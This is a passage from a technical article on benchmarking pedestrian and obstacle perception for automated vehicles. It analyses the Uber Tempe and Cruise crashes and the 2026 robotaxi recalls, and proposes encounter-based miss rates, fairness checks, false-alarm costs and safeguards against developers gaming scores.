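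The speeds in the NTSB's table allow a rough estimate of what immediate braking would have achieved. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash, and stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². Police estimated that the car could brake at 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited its build-up to 5 m/s² per second. Within both limits, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph (56 km/h). With the build-up of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph (37 km/h).

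To stop in time under Uber's original limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had detected the pedestrian 3.5 seconds before that.

Two other safeguards failed. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

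A pixel score on camera images would have been of little use here, because the classifications in the NTSB's table came from lidar and radar. An object score would have counted the pedestrian as missed in every frame if a match required the class "pedestrian", but as detected for nearly the whole 5.6 seconds if any reported object counted. Neither result would have shown that the system discarded her tracking history, which made the wrong labels so dangerous.

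A track test like Thatcham's could have exposed the fault, and so could a planner-centric comparison if the recordings included someone crossing away from a crosswalk. In a later simulation by Piazzoni and colleagues, a tracker that kept losing a crossing pedestrian's history caused a similar failure. The situation was also foreseeable, since Uber's operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training prepared them for it.

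After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then ran the crash recordings through a September 2018 version. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at 88 m and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The version included other changes, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of keeping past positions. Developers who know which crash they will be judged on can also fix that case without fixing similar ones.

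### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the robotaxi then dragged her underneath it for 20 feet (6 m) and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. A detection that brief may not start a track and so may never reach the planner.

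Fox Business lists three errors from Exponent's findings: the software missed the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged where the car was. The car tried to pull over to the kerb at 7.7 mph (12 km/h) instead of making an emergency stop, although it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

A benchmark of ordinary street scenes would have had little chance of predicting this. People in such datasets stand, walk or ride in front of the camera, and a pair of legs at the edge of a wide-angle side view would be rare even in a large collection. A dedicated object test with partly hidden people right beside the car could have shown that the detector loses them. Most of the consequence-based scores described earlier would also have missed the case. Time to collision and required deceleration measure the approach to a collision, but this injury also depended on what the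 car did afterwards. A system test would have needed to continue past the first contact, with a dummy under the car.

Koopman argues that the car could have avoided the dragging entirely by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved again after hitting a pedestrian. To follow this rule, the car would have to detect that it had hit someone, but it wouldn't have to locate the person. Koopman also finds that the robotaxi had several possible ways to avoid the first impact.

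This account comes from a partly redacted report of an investigation that Cruise commissioned. In a statement, Cruise acknowledges that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly on the grounds that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Smoke and construction zones

Two US recalls in the summer of 2026 came after robotaxis drove into places they should have avoided. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, recalled its whole fleet in July after one of its vehicles entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke on 20 June. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote employee then helped it reverse out. According to the recall report, quoted in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026), the software "may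 fail to detect heavy smoke".

That is a perception fault, but a different kind from missing a person, and the common scores don't measure it. Smoke has no fixed shape to put a box around, so average precision for objects leaves it out. It also isn't one of the 19 classes that Cityscapes scores, so a network could get a perfect mIoU there without recognising smoke. A pixel score could cover smoke if the organisers added a class and collected images. Driving the vehicle towards artificial smoke on a track would test its response directly, including whether it slows down when it can't see ahead. Barmann's account mentions no injuries, but firefighters work in such places, and smoke can hide them from cameras.

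The other recall, in June, covered nearly 3,900 Waymo vehicles. In more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona, Waymo cars had failed to recognise active construction zones or closed ramps on freeways. Perception was less clearly at fault here. A car might miss the cones, or it might detect every cone but fail to identify the road as closed. An object score would reveal only the first fault. A track test with a realistic closure would reveal either fault, but would not show which one had occurred.

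Robotaxi companies usually carry out such recalls by sending new software to the cars. A recall is therefore good evidence that a fault existed, but its size is a poor measure of how often the fault occurred, because every vehicle with the same software needs the update.

### Needless braking and harmless misses

Every trial in Kidd and Spivey's study had a dummy in the car's path. A car that braked at every crossing, with or without a pedestrian, would have achieved a perfect result, so the study can't show whether the Subaru's success came with more false alarms. Finding out would require driving many kilometres in ordinary conditions and counting how often the car braked unnecessarily.

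Needless braking is also risky, because a driver behind may not stop in time. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test fleet had in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber car. These collisions alone don't show that the Uber cars braked without cause, since human drivers also get hit from behind at lights. But Uber was concerned enough about needless braking to accept a one-second delay in emergencies.

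It is doubtful that the delay was necessary. Uber told the NTSB that removing it, along with other changes, had not led to more hard braking for false emergencies. But the company was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its experience is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph. In its November 2026 proposal, NHTSA is still asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

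Harmless misses are just as hard to count. Uber's vehicles had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash. On some of those trips, the software may have relabelled a crossing pedestrian several times, and the car may have passed safely only because the person was further away or walking faster. Investigators would need to know how often that happened to estimate how dangerous the relabelling was. Because they work backwards from a crash, they can prove that a fault can kill without being able to tell how likely it is to do so.

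Crash statistics for large numbers of cars avoid part of this problem, because crash rates can be compared without knowing what each car perceived. Kidd and Spivey cite a 2022 study in which pedestrian emergency braking reduced the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%. The study found no benefit in the dark on unlit roads, and nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in darkness. An average over all conditions therefore hides the same weakness that appeared in the track tests.

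## Designing a benchmark that measures consequences

Unlike a crash investigation, a benchmark can measure how often a perception fault occurs. Its designers first have to decide what to count, which people to include and how to penalize false alarms. Each decision can change which of two detectors ranks higher, even when their outputs stay the same.

### What the safety standards ask for

The ISO 21448 standard covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, such as when a detector misses people in the rain. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) explains that the standard requires the remaining risk of a driving function to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. Developers can use these criteria to derive performance targets for a single part, such as the detector. They must also evaluate how the system responds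 to triggering conditions, the specific conditions that can set off hazardous behaviour.

A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some possible inputs, developers must identify and report this to whoever builds the larger system.

A single average over all conditions would hide such a limit, whether it averages IoU or missed people. A useful score also has to connect to harm at vehicle level. For pedestrians, the connection could be

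tolerable misses per encounter = tolerable collisions per km / (encounters per km × share of misses that end in a collision).

Suppose a regulator tolerates one such collision in 10 million km, a car has to brake for a person every 100 km, and half of all misses end in a collision. The car then has 100,000 encounters in 10 million km and can miss at most two people, or one in 50,000. These inputs are made up, but a developer could estimate real ones. Nobody has a comparable formula that turns a tolerable collision rate into a required mIoU.

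### Counting encounters instead of frames

An encounter runs from the moment the car might have to brake for a person until the car has stopped or passed them. The encounter counts as missed if the system reports the person too late for the car to stop, or loses them for so long that the car can no longer stop. Scattered single-frame misses therefore don't make an encounter missed.

Encounters also make the statistics honest. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

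(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

To show a miss rate below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

Thirty thousand frames would be easy to collect, since a camera running at 12 frames per second records them in 42 minutes. But successive frames show the same people in the same clothes and light, so their results are not independent. If the results of any two frames in a clip have a correlation of ρ, then m frames carry as much information as

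m / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

independent ones. A nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames, half a second apart. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about two.

Patel and Jung tested whether lidar detectors for cars kept the share of false detections below fixed limits when the distance, weather or dataset changed. They got a definite answer in 168 of 240 tests when they treated frames as independent, but in only five when they treated each recording as one unit. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 scenes, so a result with no failures would put an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.05% if each frame counts as independent and 2% if each scene does. For the 45 KITTI drives in the study, the bound would be nearly 7%. Even scenes may not be independent, because several can come from one drive, with the same vehicle, day and weather.

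Some video benchmarks already come closer to measuring consequences. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) reports pixel, object and video scores, and methods that use several frames did better on the longer sequences. None of the public street datasets described so far contains close to 30,000 independent encounters in which a car had to brake for a person. Simulation and staged tests can supply more, but the result then depends on how closely they resemble real streets.

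### When a person counts as found

The best threshold is the one at which the vehicle reacts. If the tester doesn't know that threshold, they should report results for several, because the choice can multiply the number of missed people, as it did in Brüggemann and colleagues' images.

The matching rule can also nearly erase the difference between two systems. Liao and colleagues compared a car's own lidar detector with a version that also received data from roadside sensors. When they scored the boxes by ordinary overlap from the car's viewpoint, the roadside data raised average precision over all classes from 57.0% to 67.5%. When they scored the same boxes with EC-IoU, which gives more weight to an object's near side, the figures were 55.1% and 55.8%. The roadside data helped the car find objects, but the predicted boxes tended to be slightly too far away. Whether that error matters for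 planning depends on the planner's safety margin.

A benchmark should count a detection as correct if its class label would make the car brake. It should still report wrong labels separately, because changing labels contributed to the Tempe crash.

A consequence benchmark also has to count processing time, starting when the camera takes the picture. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) describes a segmentation method for unfamiliar objects that needs 7.7 seconds per image on the graphics card used in the tests. A car at 50 km/h covers 107 metres in that time, but an offline score treats the mask as if it were available immediately.

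Designers could also base the pass mark on human drivers. Liao and colleagues cite *SHARD*, in which Mori and Peters (2024) explored pass and fail criteria inspired by human perception. Driverless trains present the same problem, and *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses measures of both the probability of human error and the distance at which a driver detects an obstacle.

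The distance is more useful for a car because a tester can compare it with the stopping distance. Suppose attentive drivers notice a person in dark clothes at 30 metres on an unlit road. Software that detected the person at the same distance would pass a test that only required it to match human drivers, but a car travelling at 72 km/h needs 39 metres to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier. The pass mark should therefore be the longer of the two distances, or the car should have to drive more slowly at night.

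### Which people matter

Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, which adds boxes around people to the Cityscapes images. The standard ranking uses a "reasonable" subset, which includes only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, found that this filter can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car.

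They replaced it with categories computed from segmentation masks. For each box, the masks show how many pixels belong to that person, how many to other people and how many to objects such as cars. This sorts the 2,549 people in the validation set into five groups:

- 348 clearly visible people in the foreground,
- 1,269 clearly visible people in the background,
- 364 people hidden mainly by objects,
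- 438 people hidden mainly by other people,
- 130 people hidden by both.

The foreground begins at the braking distance for 30 km/h on a slippery road, which the team puts at 22 metres. An adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall.

Feifel and colleagues also sorted false alarms into boxes with the right position but the wrong size, boxes close to a real person, and "ghost detections" unrelated to any person. They argue that ghost detections disrupt driving most. They then trained four network designs 11 times each and computed the log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

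| Network design | "Reasonable" people, all false alarms | Foreground people, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The same design comes first in both columns, but the other three are in reverse order. Chance could explain the order of the last two, whose confidence intervals overlap. It is less likely to explain why MDLA-UP-34 dropped from second place to last.

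The foreground rule misclassifies some children because it uses height in pixels. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches the 190-pixel limit only at about 14 metres, so between 14 and 22 metres the rule puts the child in the background although the car could not stop in time. A child mostly hidden by a van falls outside the foreground at any distance. The limit also suits only one speed. At 50 km/h, the team's formula gives a braking distance of 45 metres, where an adult is about 93 pixels tall. Measuring distance with lidar or stereo cameras would avoid the height problem.

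A zone can also be too small. The nearest of Brüggemann and colleagues' three zones is 12.5 metres long, and within it emergency braking from 50 km/h can no longer prevent a collision. A benchmark restricted to that zone would test detectors only when it was too late to avoid a collision by braking from that speed.

*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) uses what the car would have to do to determine which objects on a highway are relevant to safe driving, and includes any object whose relevance is in doubt. This makes the test stricter than necessary and adds some labelling work, but the test is less likely to hide a dangerous miss by wrongly excluding a person.

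### Charging for false alarms

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark that shows how pixel and object scores can diverge. Its obstacle track contains 327 images with 388 obstacles on the road, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. The pixel score is average precision computed over pixels. For the object score, an obstacle counts as found if its adjusted IoU, which works like Brüggemann and colleagues' fair IoU, exceeds a threshold. These are the results of three methods at a threshold of 0.25.

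| Method | Pixel score | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 85.1 | 136 | 151 |
| SynBoost | 70.3 | 133 | 352 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6 | 79 | 580 |

Road inpainting had the worst pixel score of the three methods and raised the most false alarms, but it missed the fewest obstacles. Compared with maximized entropy, it found 57 more obstacles and raised 429 more false alarms, so it is the better method if missing an obstacle is worse than raising about 7.5 false alarms. The benchmark's main object score, an F1 score averaged over several thresholds, weights both errors equally and ranks maximized entropy first, as the pixel score does.

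The overlap threshold changes this calculation. At 0.75, road inpainting missed 240 obstacles and maximized entropy missed 247, but road inpainting raised 437 more false alarms. A miss would now have to count as much as more than 62 false alarms for road inpainting to rank higher. A designer who sets a strict overlap threshold makes a cautious method look worse, perhaps without intending to.

Both sets of counts depend on how the benchmark turns each method's output into a mask, which is another choice that favours pixel-level performance. By default, it uses the setting that gives the best pixel-level F1 score, but a method tuned to find objects might use a different one.

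Newer methods have nearly solved the pixel version of this task. SAFe scores 95.5 on the same obstacle track. But on OoDIS, which adds labels for individual objects to this benchmark, SAFe's average precision for road obstacles is 41.7, or 66.7 if a 50% overlap counts as a match. Both object scores are the best that Delić and colleagues report for any method, so the gap between pixel and object scores remains large in 2026.

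Ideally, testers would measure false alarms by needless braking per kilometre on long drives with no one in the way. Feifel and colleagues offer a simpler substitute for images. They find the highest confidence threshold at which a detector misses as few foreground people as it can, then count the ghost detections at that threshold. FPN-ResNet-50, the design with the worst standard score, had the best result, with 0.48 ghosts per image. Seven of the 44 trained detectors missed someone in the foreground even at a confidence threshold of 0.01.

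### Sampling conditions and people

A benchmark needs a list of conditions before anyone collects images. For pedestrian detection, *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) suggests lighting, occlusion, clothing, pedestrian density and situational context. It also calls for a required detection range for each scenario. Including clothing in such a list might have prompted someone to test the reflective strips that defeated pedestrian detection in two production cars on a test track.

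Testing every combination to the same standard is impractical. Four kinds of lighting, three of clothing and two levels of occlusion make 24 combinations, which at 30,000 encounters each would require 720,000. Designers can save effort by weighting each condition by how often it occurs:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of encounters in condition c × miss rate in condition c).

If 1% of encounters happen in rain at night, a 1% miss rate in those conditions adds only one miss per 10,000 encounters overall. Showing that the miss rate in those conditions is no higher than 1% takes about 300 encounters in rain at night without a miss.

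The same calculation lets a system be a hundred times more dangerous to anyone who walks in the rain at night. If the 1% were wheelchair users instead, few people would accept this. Each group of people therefore needs its own limit, however small the group is.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors for unequal treatment by posture and by which joints were hidden. Their measure, the equal opportunity difference, is the gap in recall between two groups:

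EOD = recall for group 1 − recall for group 2.

Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or the head. This is a risk for people who step out from behind parked cars, which hide the legs first. The Cascade R-CNN detector had both the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, so accuracy and fairness did not conflict in this test.

A benchmark should make the same comparison by age and skin tone, but it needs many people in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 2% and 3%, a tester needs about 3,800 independent encounters per group. The groups should also be compared at similar distances, with similar lighting and occlusion. Children look smaller than adults at the same distance, and matching them by height in pixels would remove part of the disadvantage the test should measure. Annotators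 struggle to judge the age or skin tone of a distant figure, so staged encounters with known participants would give more reliable labels than street recordings.

### Which disturbances to apply

Weather, dirt and poor light affect perception far more often than attackers do. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* applies 15 synthetic corruptions to images for segmentation, and reports that synthetic corruptions can substitute for real changes in conditions. A consequence benchmark could apply the same corruptions and report which one causes the most missed encounters, which may not be the one that lowers mIoU most.

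Results for each type of disturbance are more informative than an average. On the public results table of WildDash, a benchmark of difficult road scenes, two entries have nearly the same overall panoptic quality, 27.8% and 27.4%, but particles in the air lower one's score by 22% and the other's by 42%. That difference would matter to a company choosing between them for use in a dusty or snowy region.

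Adversarial attacks belong in a separate part of the benchmark. An attack score measures whether someone could deliberately hide a person from the model, and adding it to a miss rate for ordinary streets would produce a number with no clear meaning.

### Label errors

Measuring a very low miss rate requires very accurate labels. Suppose annotators wrongly mark a person in 0.1% of 30,000 encounters, perhaps because of a poster or a statue. A perfect detector would then appear to miss 30 people, but 30,000 encounters can show a miss rate below one in 10,000 only if there are no misses, so someone has to check every apparent miss by hand.

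Checking only the misses biases the results, because it removes labelling errors that lower the detector's score and leaves those that raise it. A small, dark figure overlooked by both the annotator and the detector never appears as a miss. If the detector finds the figure, the benchmark counts a false alarm. Such labelling errors are most likely for distant people, on whom annotators agree least. A second sensor can find some of these people, and staged encounters avoid the problem because the organisers know where everyone is.

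Labelling rules cause further errors. According to Chan and colleagues, the older obstacle dataset LostAndFound marks children as unusual objects but not other people, and contains several clear mistakes. At least three people reviewed each image in their own dataset. Patel and Jung had to set aside 2,454 detections in KITTI, about 8% of the total, because they lay on vans or in regions without labels, and nobody could tell whether they were wrong. Including these detections didn't change any of the study's stable results.

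### How developers could game the score

If a benchmark limits only false alarms, a detector can pass by reporting nothing. Patel and Jung's measure counts a frame with no accepted detections as error-free, so a detector that rejects nearly everything meets any limit. When a threshold they carried over to a new condition met a 1% limit there, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. They therefore require every passing result to be reported with the share of correct detections the threshold kept.

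A score that counts only misses has the opposite loophole, since a detector can do well by reporting people everywhere. Drawing oversized boxes is a subtler way to exploit it. In Liao and colleagues' comparison of nine detectors, camera-based models looked much better by USC, which tolerates such boxes, than by ordinary position error. Pairing such a score with a measure of needless braking would remove most of the incentive to report extra people or oversized boxes.

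Developers could also shift errors between categories. Patel and Jung had to use the detector's own distance estimate to classify false detections as "near" or "far", because a false detection has no true distance. For missed people, a benchmark can and should use true positions. Otherwise, a detector could improve its close-range result by reporting people as further away than they are.

Someone who knows the test images can adjust thresholds until the result looks good. Chan and colleagues keep their labels private and score submissions on their own server, but warn that researchers may still overfit to the benchmark over time. Patel and Jung recorded and dated their limits before computing any outcome. Organisers could ask entrants to do the same, and could change the encounters every year.

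### Two invented models, line by line

The numbers in this table are invented. Both models processed the same 3,000 independent encounters, 300 of which involved children, and 10,000 km of driving with nobody in the way.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU over 19 classes | 81.9% | 81.2% | A |
| Recall for all labelled people in all frames | 78% | 84% | B |
| Missed encounters | 3 of 3,000 | 15 of 3,000 | A |
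| Missed encounters with children | 1 of 300 | 9 of 300 | A |
| Needless hard braking per 10,000 km | 40 | 15 | B |

Model A leads by 0.7 mIoU points, more than the usual variation between training runs, and draws cleaner edges around roads and buildings. Its higher mIoU is not a reason to expect it to be safer, even though the model also missed fewer encounters.

Model B has higher recall for people because it is better at detecting distant ones, who make up most of the labels. A developer who replaced mIoU with a count of people detected would choose B.

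Model A's misses are mostly single frames that a tracker can bridge. Model B loses a few people for seconds at a time, typically when a parked car hides their legs. These long gaps hardly affect its recall, but they cause five times as many missed encounters as Model A has. If the models were equally safe and never missed the same encounter, 18 misses would split this unevenly less than 1% of the time. The results are far from showing that Model A's miss rate is as low as one in 50,000. With three misses in 3,000 encounters, its true rate could be as high as 0.26%.

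Model B misses 3% of encounters with children and 0.2% of those with adults, a difference that can't be seen in its overall miss rate of 0.5%. Model A missed one child, but one miss is too little evidence to call the model fair, because its true miss rate for children could be as high as 1.6%.

Model A brakes hard needlessly almost three times as often as Model B. If a car has one relevant encounter every 100 km, 3,000 encounters correspond to 300,000 km of driving. Over that distance, Model A would miss 12 fewer people than Model B but brake hard needlessly 750 more times. Model A is the better choice if missing one person is worse than about 63 needless hard stops.
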